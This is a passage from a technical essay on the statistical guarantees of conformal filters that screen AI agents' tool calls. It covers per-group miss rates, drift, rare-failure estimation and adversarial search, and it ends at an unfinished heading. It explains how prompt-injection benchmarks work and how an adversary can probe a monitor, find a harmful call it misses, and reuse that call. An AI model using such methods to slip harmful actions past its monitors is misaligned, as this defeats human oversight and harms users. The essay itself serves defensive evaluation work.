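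CORA's theorem limits the share of all *proposed* actions that are both harmful and executed. This is smaller than the share of executed actions that are harmful, which Feng and colleagues describe when they write that a 1% budget ensures that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. On the paper's benchmark of 150 hand-written harmful tasks, harmful executed steps made up 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of executed ones. The theorem does not cover either figure, because these tasks were written separately from the calibration data. A larger problem is that harmful actions are rare in ordinary use. If fewer than 5% of proposed actions are harmful, a system that runs everything meets a 5% budget. The tool-call filter avoids this problem by calibrating on harmful calls only.

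CORA's evaluation also depends on its step labels, which come from an automated judge. Two of the judge's three prompts tell it to treat an action as harmless when the evidence is insufficient, so it tends not to count doubtful harms.

### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose that the filter's true miss rate is exactly 1%, and that its harmful calls are of two kinds.

| Kind of harmful call | Calls | Misses | Miss rate |
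|---|---|---|---|
| File and shell commands | 9,500 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Payments | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The guarantee is valid, but about one in six harmful payments still goes through. More testing on the same mixture of calls would confirm the 1% figure, and would reveal the problem only if someone counted payments separately.

Real classifiers show differences of this size. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three families of models that classify images by matching them to class names in text. They calibrated the models for 90% coverage on about 25,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, then tested them on sketches of the same classes. Average coverage was about 86%, but coverage for the worst class was about zero, and 10–12% of classes were below 70%. With 50 sketches per class,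 almost no class would fall below 70% by chance if its true coverage were 90%.

The change from photographs to sketches breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee does not apply to these figures. The result for new photographs, where it does apply, is more relevant to random errors. Average coverage on those photographs met the target, but coverage for the worst class was about 20%.

Coverage was poor mostly in the classes that the models classified badly. On the sketches, the prediction set included the correct class 97–99% of the time when the model's top prediction was right and 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. But accuracy on the photographs hardly predicted which classes would have poor coverage on the sketches. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the share of classes with coverage below 70% stayed at 10–13%.

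### Why no method can cover every case

Ideally, the 1% would hold for each harmful call, whatever its features. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no distribution-free method can guarantee this and still be useful. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) credits a version of the result to a 2005 work by Vovk and colleagues, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the result in a different way.

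The filter example shows why this is true. Suppose a filter is guaranteed to block each possible harmful call with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution of harmful calls. Take any call, such as a harmless request to list the files in a folder, and imagine a world where this exact call is harmful but makes up only one in a billion harmful calls. The guarantee applies there too, so the filter must block the call at least 99% of the time. But 999 calibration calls from that world will almost certainly not include it, and they will look just like calibration calls from the real world. Since the filter's threshold depends only on those calls, the filter must also block the request about 99% of the time in the real world. The same argument applies to every other harmless call, so the filter is no better than one that assigns suspicion scores at random. When the prediction is a number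 rather than a class, the corresponding result is an interval of infinite expected length.

Barber and colleagues looked for weaker guarantees that would still be useful. One keeps the miss rate within α for every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases, without naming the groups in advance. Calibrating the whole filter to a miss rate of αδ achieves this, and they show that no distribution-free method can do much better. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, the filter would need an overall miss rate of 0.05%. Calibrating it would require at least 1,999 harmful calls, and the filter would block many more harmless calls.

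### Calibrating each group separately

Groups are much easier to protect when the operator names a short list of them in advance. The operator sorts the calibration calls into these groups and sets a separate threshold for each, using only that group's calls. The original proof then applies within each group.

The main drawback of setting a separate threshold for each group is the amount of data required. A 1% miss rate requires at least 99 harmful calls in every group, and 999 for the moderate spread described earlier. If payments are 5% of harmful calls, a random sample has to contain about 2,000 harmful calls to include 99 payments, and about 20,000 to include 999. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) points out that no distribution-free bound can apply to a group with no calibration cases. The payment threshold will also be lower than the common one, so the filter will block more harmless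 payments.

Small groups also make the results hard to check. For new photographs, separate calibration raised coverage for Sharma and Dutta's worst class from about 20% to 52–55%, still far below the 90% target. But each class had only about 25 photographs for calibration and 25 for testing. Even if the guarantee held for every class, about one class in a thousand would be expected to score 56% or lower by chance, so the worst class's shortfall is no evidence of a fault. On the sketches, coverage for the worst class was zero with thresholds calibrated separately on photographs. Thresholds set from labeled sketches raised it to 75%, but only to about 53% when there were just 15 labeled sketches per class, or 15,000 in all.

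*Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) offers a compromise for rare classes by limiting the unweighted average of the groups' miss rates, so that each group counts equally regardless of size. In the table above this average is about 8%, which exposes the problem with payments. But with K groups, a limit of α on the average still allows a single group a miss rate of Kα, which is 20% for 20 kinds of call and a 1% limit.

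*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a filter separately for different parts of a tool call. A call to send an email, for example, has a recipient and a body. Text from a web page may legitimately influence the body, but it should not determine the recipient. The paper therefore assigns each field a role, such as *target* (where the action goes), *credential*, *command* or *content*, and gives each role its own threshold. The score compares how closely a field resembles untrusted text with how closely it resembles the user's request. A *violation* occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the filter allows it.

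One test compared a single threshold with separate thresholds on recorded runs of six language models in AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. The recorded attacks were divided at random between calibration and test data, so they count as random errors here, unlike attacks by someone who is studying the filter. Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on violations averaged over all fields allows violations in up to about 8% of target fields. In AgentDojo, with GPT-4o and a 10% limit on the average, a single threshold allowed violations in 10.5% of target fields, while separate thresholds allowed none. In InjecAgent, with GPT-4o-mini, a single threshold kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked target field.

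Separate thresholds reduced the agents' usefulness. Across the six models, agents completed 35.1% of tasks with no defense. This fell to 9.9% when the filter rejected suspicious calls, and to 25.2% when it replaced suspicious fields with trusted values. The last two figures are estimates from the recordings, because nobody ran the agents again after an intervention.

There were also too few examples of credentials, the rarest role. Each calibration set contained between 0 and 22 credential fields, far fewer than the 99 needed for a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands, and they acknowledge that the resulting guarantee covers only the pool. They observed no credential violations, but that result comes from only a few fields and is not a guarantee.

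The guarantee for targets has the same weakness as CORA's budget, because it counts clean fields as well as attacked ones. Between 85% and 94% of the target fields in the benchmark were attacked, so this made little difference to the results. In a deployment where only one target field in a hundred is attacked, a filter that allows every attack would meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues describe the remedy of calibrating on attacked fields alone.

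One of their comparisons distinguishes the effect of separating the roles from that of the conformal correction. They calibrated thresholds under one set of conditions and tested them with other models and attacks, with a 2% limit for target fields. A single conformal threshold met the limit in 57.5% of cases on average, while separate conformal thresholds for each role met it in all of them. Separate thresholds set without the conformal correction also met it in every case, so the robustness to new conditions came from separating the roles. When they reset the thresholds on labeled data from the new conditions, the conformal version met the limit in 97.5% of cases, compared with 89.4% without the correction.

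Groups can also be defined by what a system decides. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) give the example of a treatment policy that is safe on average but unsafe when it recommends surgery. Calibrating for each decision is harder than calibrating for each kind of input, because changing the prediction sets also changes which patients the policy recommends for surgery. Their method is designed to handle this circularity.

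### Steps and whole tasks

Lin and colleagues showed that a rate per call does not determine a rate per task. The difference is larger for long tasks when the guarantee limits the share of *steps* that do harm. An agent could take one harmful action in every 20-step task and still meet a 5% limit.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, found this effect in recorded AgentDojo runs. They used 984 episodes from each of two 14-billion-parameter models and calibrated a gate to limit the harmful share of executed steps. That share stayed within its budget, but in three of the four settings they report, the share of episodes with harm was the same as with no gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%). This gate scored each proposed action without using the earlier ones, so missing context may partly explain its failure.

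Yu and colleagues propose calibrating on whole episodes instead. The loss for an episode is 1 if any of a fixed list of harms occurs before the gate stops the run, and 0 otherwise. A more lenient threshold lets the run continue for longer, which can never lower the loss, so conformal risk control applies. The steps within an episode may depend on one another in any way, because only the episodes have to be exchangeable. With 492 calibration episodes, average harm per episode stayed below every budget they report. But at strict budgets the gates stopped almost every episode, especially with one of the two models.

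For the tool-call filter, this means collecting 999 tasks rather than 999 calls. Yu and colleagues prove that recorded runs reproduce live ones if, among other conditions, a filter does nothing until it ends the run. A filter that blocks one call and lets the agent continue doesn't meet this condition. The agent may try the same thing in another way, and runs recorded without the filter can't be used to tell what it would try. The operator therefore has to either end each task at the first blocked call or collect the calibration runs with the filter in operation.

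### Ordinary drift

The mixture of calls changes over time even when nobody is trying to cause failures. Suppose 80% of harmful calls at calibration were file calls and 20% were emails, and the shares are now equal. The density ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for file calls and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for emails. If the threshold hasn't been updated, the miss rate could rise to Mα, or 2.5%.

*Weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for a change like this. It weights each calibration call, and the new call, in proportion to its density ratio instead of counting each one equally. The operator sets the threshold so that the new call and the calibration calls below the threshold together have at most 1% of the total weight.

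With 799 file calls, 200 emails and a new email, the total weight is about 1,002, so the limit is about 10. If the least suspicious calibration calls are all emails, only three can lie below the threshold, because together with the new email they already weigh 4 × 2.5 = 10. The threshold therefore drops from the 10th lowest score to the 4th. If they are all file calls, the threshold rises to the 13th lowest score, because file calls are now less common.

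The guarantee is exact if the operator knows the ratio and if file calls and emails are each the same as before. In practice, the operator usually has to estimate the ratio, which can work well. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports that coverage fell when the distribution of the property being predicted changed, and that weights estimated from data restored it. But estimated weights can also fail badly, according to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*.

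CORA uses a version of this method for changes in which phone apps people use. It estimates the ratio for each app from unlabeled records and limits very large and very small weights. Feng and colleagues don't claim that this restores the original guarantee. The method suits CORA's budget, which counts all proposed actions, better than it would suit the tool-call filter, whose ratio concerns only harmful calls.

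An operator with enough harmful calls of each kind can set separate thresholds and does not need the ratio. If the thresholds for file calls and emails each have a 1% limit, the overall limit stays at 1% however the proportions change. But neither weights nor separate thresholds help if the emails themselves change, for instance because a new version of the agent writes harmful emails that look more ordinary. The operator then needs newly labeled emails.

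## Judging rare errors at large scale

A filter that screens many calls can miss harmful ones every day without exceeding the 1% limit on its miss rate. Suppose the agent makes a million tool calls a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. The filter then receives 100 harmful calls a day, and at a miss rate of 1% it lets one through on average, or about 365 a year. This can happen even if nobody attacks the filter and the calls are perfectly exchangeable with the calibration set. An operator who can tolerate only one missed call in ten years needs a miss rate of about one in 365,000. A filter may well be that good, but proving it would require either a great deal of data or assumptions that coverage guarantees normally avoid.

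### The chance of at least one miss

Say that each of N harmful calls has the same probability p of getting through, and that the misses are independent. The filter blocks all N with probability (1−p)^N, so

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1−p)^N.

Suppose there are N = 100 harmful calls a day, each with an independent p = 1% chance of an error. The chance of at least one error is 63% over a day and 99.9% over a week, which has 700 harmful calls.

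The expected number of misses, Np, is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The paper approximates the chance of at least one harmful output by Np, which equals 1, but this approximation works only when Np is well below 1. Here, Np is the expected number of harmful outputs per day, and the chance of at least one is again 63%.

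The chance of any miss also depends on whether misses coincide, as it did for the 20 harmful calls in one task. The same average of one miss a day may mean thirty on one day each month and none on the others. The chance of any miss is at most Np, however the misses are related.

### The smallest miss rate that n cases support

The threshold's position among the n calibration scores, ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, is at most n only if α is at least 1/(n+1). For any smaller α, the filter must block every call. The 999 harmful calls in the example therefore support a miss rate of 0.1% at best. A miss rate of one in a million requires 999,999 harmful calls.

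A cleverer distribution-free method would not get far below this floor, for much the same reason that none can protect every call. Suppose the request to list a folder's files made up one in 1,000 harmful calls. A calibration set of 999 harmful calls would still omit it with probability 37%. If the filter let the request run whenever the set omitted it, the miss rate would be at least 0.37 × 1/1000, or about 370 in a million. A set without the request is the same whether or not the request is harmful. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a million, the filter would therefore have to block the request at least 99.7% of the time given such a set, even if the request is harmless, and do the same for every other harmless call.

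Collecting 999,999 harmful calls at 100 a day would take 27 years, and reviewers would have to find them among ten billion calls. A language model could generate a million harmful calls much sooner, but the guarantee would then apply to generated calls rather than real ones.

Small departures from exchangeability also matter more at such low rates. If one in 10,000 harmful calls is of a new kind, the total variation distance ρ is 0.01 percentage points. This is negligible for a filter with a 1% limit, but it raises the bound α + ρ from one in a million to 101 in a million for a filter with the stricter limit. Harmful calls that reviewers fail to recognize can weaken the guarantee as much if they are equally common.

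### What a test without failures shows

The operator may want to test a finished filter instead of setting a threshold. Suppose the filter blocks all n harmful calls in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the calls are independent draws from the deployment distribution, the chance of blocking all n is (1−p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

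If the filter misses none of 999 harmful calls in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 0.3%. A single miss would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.47%, where n is the number of harmful calls tested. The table gives the figures for the filter when it receives 36,500 harmful calls a year.

| Miss rate | Expected misses per year | Chance of at least one per year | Harmful calls needed to set a threshold | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
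|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 365 | over 99.9% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.01% | 3.65 | 97% | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 0.365 | 31% | 99,999 | 299,572 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0365 | 3.6% | 999,999 | 2,995,731 |

Passing the test is harder than the last column suggests, because a filter that only just meets the requirement will usually fail. If its true miss rate is exactly 0.01%, it has a 5% chance of blocking all 29,956 calls. The chance rises to 74% if the true miss rate is 0.001%, a tenth of the rate the operator is trying to demonstrate.

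### Tuning a threshold and certifying a finished system

The last two columns of the table differ by a factor of three, which has led to some confusion about how much conformal prediction can do with little data. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show that 30 examples of dangerous situations are enough to tune a warning system to a provable miss rate of 5%. They also point out that 30 trials without a miss can't establish that rate for a fixed system. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10%, and 5% would take 59 such trials.

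Luo and colleagues apply this to a warning system for drivers. A simulator predicts where the nearby cars are going, and the system warns the driver when the predicted distance to the nearest one is below a threshold. Luo and colleagues set this threshold using situations that were actually dangerous. With 30 such situations and a 5% target, the threshold is the largest predicted distance among them. The system misses a new dangerous situation only if its predicted distance is even larger, which has a probability of 1/31, or 3.2%, by the usual rank argument. A poor simulator would cause more false alarms but would not raise this probability. Luo and colleagues report fewer than 1% false alarms in many of their set-ups, which included a robot that picks up objects.

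At 95% confidence, 30 examples give the same limit of about 9.5% on the miss rate of the particular system in use, whether they are used to tune it or to test a fixed system. The tuned system's 5% looks better because it is an average over calibration sets. For i.i.d. cases without ties, the tuned system's true miss rate exceeds a given value x exactly when all 30 calibration cases fall outside the worst fraction x of dangerous situations. This has probability (1−x)^30, which is also the chance that a fixed system with failure rate x passes all 30 trials. There is therefore a 21% chance that the tuned system misses more than 5% of dangerous situations.

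Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average guarantee suits an individual driver better than a company with a large fleet. The driver will probably meet few dangerous situations, and so mainly needs a low probability of a miss in each one. The company must also consider correlated failures, which the guarantee permits. Luo and colleagues found little correlation in two sets of driving data, but sharing one threshold across the fleet also creates dependence, because an unlucky calibration set makes every car miss more often. The operator of the tool-call filter faces the same risks as the company.

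In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) criticize three works that use conformal prediction for a different purpose, to certify control systems as safe. Each trial in these works is scored 0 if the system stays safe and 1 if it doesn't, and conformal prediction gives a set of outcomes for the next trial. The set can be "safe" or "safe or unsafe", and the second is always correct because it includes both outcomes.

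Coppola and Mazo's example has two calibration trials and a setting at which the prediction is "safe" unless both trials are unsafe. Suppose the true failure rate is 30% and the prediction should be right at least 80% of the time. The theorem behind the method guarantees that at least 4% of calibration sets achieve this. The actual figure is 9%, the share of calibration sets with two failures, for which the prediction is "safe or unsafe" and can't be wrong. The other 91% give the prediction "safe", which is right only 70% of the time. The theorem is true, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the prediction "safe" that the failure rate is at most 20%. The guarantee limits how often the prediction set is wrong, and a system with a high failure rate can meet it by producing uninformative sets. Coppola and Mazo instead recommend ordinary confidence intervals for a proportion, such as the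 Clopper–Pearson interval from 1934. The rule of three is a special case of its one-sided version.

This objection is correct, but it doesn't undermine the result of Luo and colleagues. Their threshold depends on the data and changes what the warning system does, whereas a finished controller behaves the same whatever the prediction set contains. An operator who buys a filter with a "conformal guarantee" should therefore ask whether the vendor used the calibration calls to set the filter's current threshold. If the threshold was already fixed, the calls served as a test, and the evidence is the number of them that the filter missed. The operator can also do both by setting the threshold on one batch of harmful calls and testing the filter on another.

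### The precedent in aviation software

Engineers who certify aircraft met this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this requirement is reasonable. If one type of critical system fails at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying nine hours a day each still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (about 100 million flight hours), and each aircraft has many critical systems.

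Testing can't show that software meets the requirement. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before the first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies at once would run for 114 years.

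Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from a Bayesian starting point, where the observer's earlier beliefs count as evidence too. For an observer who begins with no idea of the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an observer starts with no strong beliefs about a system's reliability and then sees it run without failure, the chance that it lasts as long again is one half. A tool-call filter that has gone a year without a miss would have an even chance of another such year and a 10% chance of nine more, assuming that conditions stay the same. The observer can be more confident only by starting with strong beliefs about the system. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts 1,000 hours, so the observer has to believe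 more or less from the start that the system meets the goal.

A good track record doesn't supply such a belief. If all we know is that a developer's last ten products met a requirement, the probability that the next one will is 11/12. Repairing faults as they appear is also slow, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so an operator who patches a filter after a miss can't simply count the old version's failure-free trials towards the new one.

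The comparison with aircraft is too pessimistic in one respect because, as Butler and Finelli acknowledge, some systems can be tested much faster than they run. If a system receives one input a month but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, it needs only about 16 days of testing for a requirement that would take over a million years to test on a flight-control system. The tool-call filter can also be tested quickly, since a computer can score a million calls in a short time. But its operator lacks enough harmful calls that resemble those in deployment, and enough people to label them.

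### Why two filters may not be enough

An operator who cannot prove that a single filter misses only one harmful call in a million might put two filters in series, each with a miss rate of 0.1%. If their misses were independent, a harmful call would get past both with probability 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million, and a few thousand calibration calls would seem enough to establish that rate.

Aviation engineers had the same hope for redundant programs written by separate teams. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder for everybody. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other versions are more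 likely to fail on it too.

Multiplying two filters' miss rates can greatly underestimate how often both miss. Suppose that 5% of harmful calls look innocent, and that each filter misses 20% of those and none of the rest. Each filter then misses 1% of harmful calls. Even if the filters miss independently among the calls that look innocent, both miss 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2% of all harmful calls, twenty times the 0.01% found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

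Testing cannot easily rule this out. In one of Butler and Finelli's scenarios, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the engineers assume independence, so they estimate one joint failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. If joint failures actually occur once in 10⁷ hours, a 100-year test will most likely contain none, and the engineers would see no reason to doubt an estimate that is wrong by a factor of about 1,000. For the two filters, the safe approach is to treat the pair as a single filter and count the harmful calls that get past both, which again requires 3/p clean trials.

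### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

With added assumptions, one can estimate failure probabilities below 1/n from n test queries. Most of the recent work concerns language models that are asked for something harmful and nearly always refuse. If none of the n queries produces a harmful answer, a simple count gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the probability p that the model responds with the harmful behavior. A query can have an elicitation probability of 2% even if the model refused it in the test. The riskiest of many deployment queries may have a much higher elicitation probability, and the method forecasts how high in three steps.

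1. Convert the elicitation probability of each test query into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, compute the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to these ten points.
3. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the riskiest of n deployment queries.

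The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of the share falls along a line at high scores. The line describes only the extremes, so the rest of the distribution may have any shape.

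They tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that can be calculated without repeated sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test and deployment size they tried, 72% were.

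The average error over all combinations was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of the probabilities are tiny, so a large ratio may make little practical difference, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Still, an operator who sees a single forecast can't tell whether it is off by more than one power of ten.

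Underestimates are the dangerous errors here, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. A 95% upper limit would be too low at most 5% of the time, so the forecasts can't serve as limits. They are best estimates that tend to overstate the risk slightly.

Jones and colleagues also estimate the chance that at least one of n queries produces a harmful answer when each query has its own probability:

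1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ).

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that p is the same for every query. They found that the chance can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed, because many small probabilities add up.

All of this assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study changes in the distribution, and they leave out users who adapt their queries to the model. Even if the distribution stays the same, the line can miss a rare kind of query that differs from the others. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that always produces the harmful answer. A test of 900 queries has a 91% chance of containing none of these, in which case its ten riskiest queries provide no information about the phrase. Among 90,000 deployment queries, an average of nine would contain it.

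### Sampling from a model made unsafe

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each test query, which researchers usually estimate by asking the model the same thing many times. Angell and colleagues show why a few attempts are not enough. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times.

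The method uses *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed. It creates an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations to make it more compliant. A judge model marks each answer sampled from this version as harmful or harmless. The method then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, and counts each harmless answer as zero. The average over all samples estimates how often the original model gives a harmful answer. If the unsafe version is harmful 20% of the time and the original one time in 10,000, then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 100 harmful answers, with an average weight of 1/2000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably produce none. In the experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

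The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions. Because it also can't be negative, it will exceed ten times the true value at most 10% of the time, but neither property limits how often it is far too low. Suppose that half of the original model's harmful answers are of a type that the unsafe version almost never gives. Most sets of 500 samples will contain no answers of that type, and the estimate will be about half the true value. The method also relies on the judge, and it requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a commercial model rarely have.

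A precise estimate for one query is also a poor guide to similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would comply rose from about one in eight million to 28% in the riskiest rewording. An operator therefore needs estimates for many queries from the deployment distribution. Angell and colleagues apply extreme value theory to such estimates to predict the risk of unseen queries. This again requires the unseen queries to resemble the tested ones.

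### Estimating the probability of a rare input

A failure can also be rare because few inputs trigger it, as when a model behaves well except on one input in a hundred million. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in small models with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. They chose tokens for which this happens on between one in 10⁵ and one in 10⁹ inputs, and found the true rates by running each model on about four billion inputs. Each estimation method was allowed 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find anything.

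One family of methods again used importance sampling, this time by searching for inputs that produce the token and weighting them by their probability. The other, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find such an input. Its main version records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the token. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

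Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but one can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. Their importance sampling also requires the probability of each input. They could calculate this in their experiments because they drew every token in an input independently from a known list. An agent's operator has no formula for the probability of the calls the agent will make.

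Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisit the problem on similar models. They point out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, so the artificial samples can be unrealistic, and that this mostly makes the estimates for rare events too high. Their own method breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six factors of 1/10. The method starts with a population of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the token. It copies these, varies the copies slightly, and repeats the process with a stricter standard until some produce the token. The varied copies must remain typical of the model. The method checks this using a probability distribution fitted to real activations, so the estimate will be wrong if that distribution is wrong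 in its tails.

Which method did better depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the artificial samples on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the artificial samples could do better because they tend to overestimate. An operator who fears missed calls more than false alarms might sensibly prefer overestimates, but a tendency to overestimate on some small models doesn't guarantee the same tendency on other models.

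Each of these methods gets below 1/n by giving up something that a coverage guarantee provides.

| Method | Added assumption or requirement | Property given up |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from ten queries (Jones and colleagues) | The highest scores follow a Gumbel tail | Validity whatever distribution the scores follow |
| Unsafe version of the model (Angell and colleagues) | Access to the weights, and an unsafe version that covers the original's harmful answers | Validity for any model, without looking inside it |
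| Search for rare inputs (Wu and Hilton) | A formula for the probability of each input | Validity when the input distribution is unknown |
| Artificial activations (Wu and Hilton) | Two parts of an activation are independent | Validity whatever distribution the activations follow |
| Product of larger probabilities (Parulekar and Liu) | The fitted distribution of activations is accurate | Validity whatever distribution the activations follow |

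They also lack the proven limit for a finite sample. Instead, they rely on a record of accuracy in experiments, which researchers can build only where finding the true answer is practical. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but commercial models answer billions of queries. Butler and Finelli made the same point about models of software failure, which experiments can refute at moderate failure rates but can't confirm at very low ones. An alarming forecast is therefore more useful to an operator than a reassuring one. If the forecast is that harmful calls will soon get through, the operator can tighten the threshold before any do, but a forecast of one miss in a million doesn't replace the three million clean trials.

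## Judging a guarantee when users are adversarial

A filter that blocks every harmful call in three million trials may still fail against someone looking for the calls it misses. The trials only bound the filter's failure rate on harmful calls that arrive by chance. An adversary chooses which calls to send, sees which ones run, and sends those again. The 1% limit still holds for the calls it was calibrated for, but an adversary can succeed more often than that.

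### How a search defeats an average

Suppose the filter always treats the same call the same way, and its true miss rate is exactly 1% when harmful calls occur in the same proportions as at calibration. The calls it misses will run every time, so an adversary needs to find only one of them.

Someone who knew nothing about the filter and tried harmful calls at random would need 100 attempts on average to get one past it. A real adversary can succeed sooner by learning from each attempt. If one call runs and a similar one is blocked, the difference between them shows what the filter reacts to. The search is faster still if the adversary can see the suspicion score or practice on a copy of the filter.

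An adversary who finds a harmful call that runs can reuse it, so the effort of the search hardly matters. If the first 99 attempts fail, the 100th runs, and the adversary repeats it successfully 900 times, 901 of 1,000 harmful calls have run, a miss rate of 90.1%. The adversary can also share the call with other people, who then don't have to search.

The density ratio M describes the same thing. Calls that score below the threshold had a 1% probability at calibration. If an adversary sends only such calls, their probability rises to 100%, so M is at least 100 and the bound Mα gives no protection.

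A stricter threshold that cuts the miss rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the average number of attempts a random search needs from 100 to 10,000, but it may slow a search that learns from its failures by less. Limiting the number of attempts may help more. If the operator closes an account after five blocked calls, a random searcher facing a 1% miss rate has only a 4.9% chance of getting a call through first. This doesn't stop an adversary who has many accounts or a copy of the filter. How well these measures work depends on how many attempts an adversary gets and how quickly they learn, neither of which is part of a coverage guarantee.

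### Calibrating on known attacks

A vendor might respond by calibrating on attacks. With 999 recorded attacks and the threshold at the 10th lowest score, the filter misses a new attack with probability at most 1% if the new attack is exchangeable with the recorded ones. That assumption is reasonable when someone copies an attack from the same public collection without checking whether it works. It also held for the randomly divided AgentDojo recordings that Rahman and colleagues used.

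Scores are not exchangeable when an adversary varies an attack until it runs. The adversary finds that attack after the threshold is set and keeps it because it scores below the threshold. In an exchangeable list, the last score would be among the ten lowest only 1% of the time, but this attack's score always is.

Adding the successful attack to the calibration set doesn't solve the problem either. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% limit, the threshold is still the 10th lowest score. If the new attack scores below all the others, the threshold drops to what used to be the 9th lowest score, and the new attack still runs as one of the misses the limit permits. After ten such attacks, the threshold equals the highest of their scores, so the other nine still run. To stop a known attack, the operator has to block it specifically or retrain the model that produces the scores, and the attacker then starts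 searching for a new one.

### A filter that people tried to break

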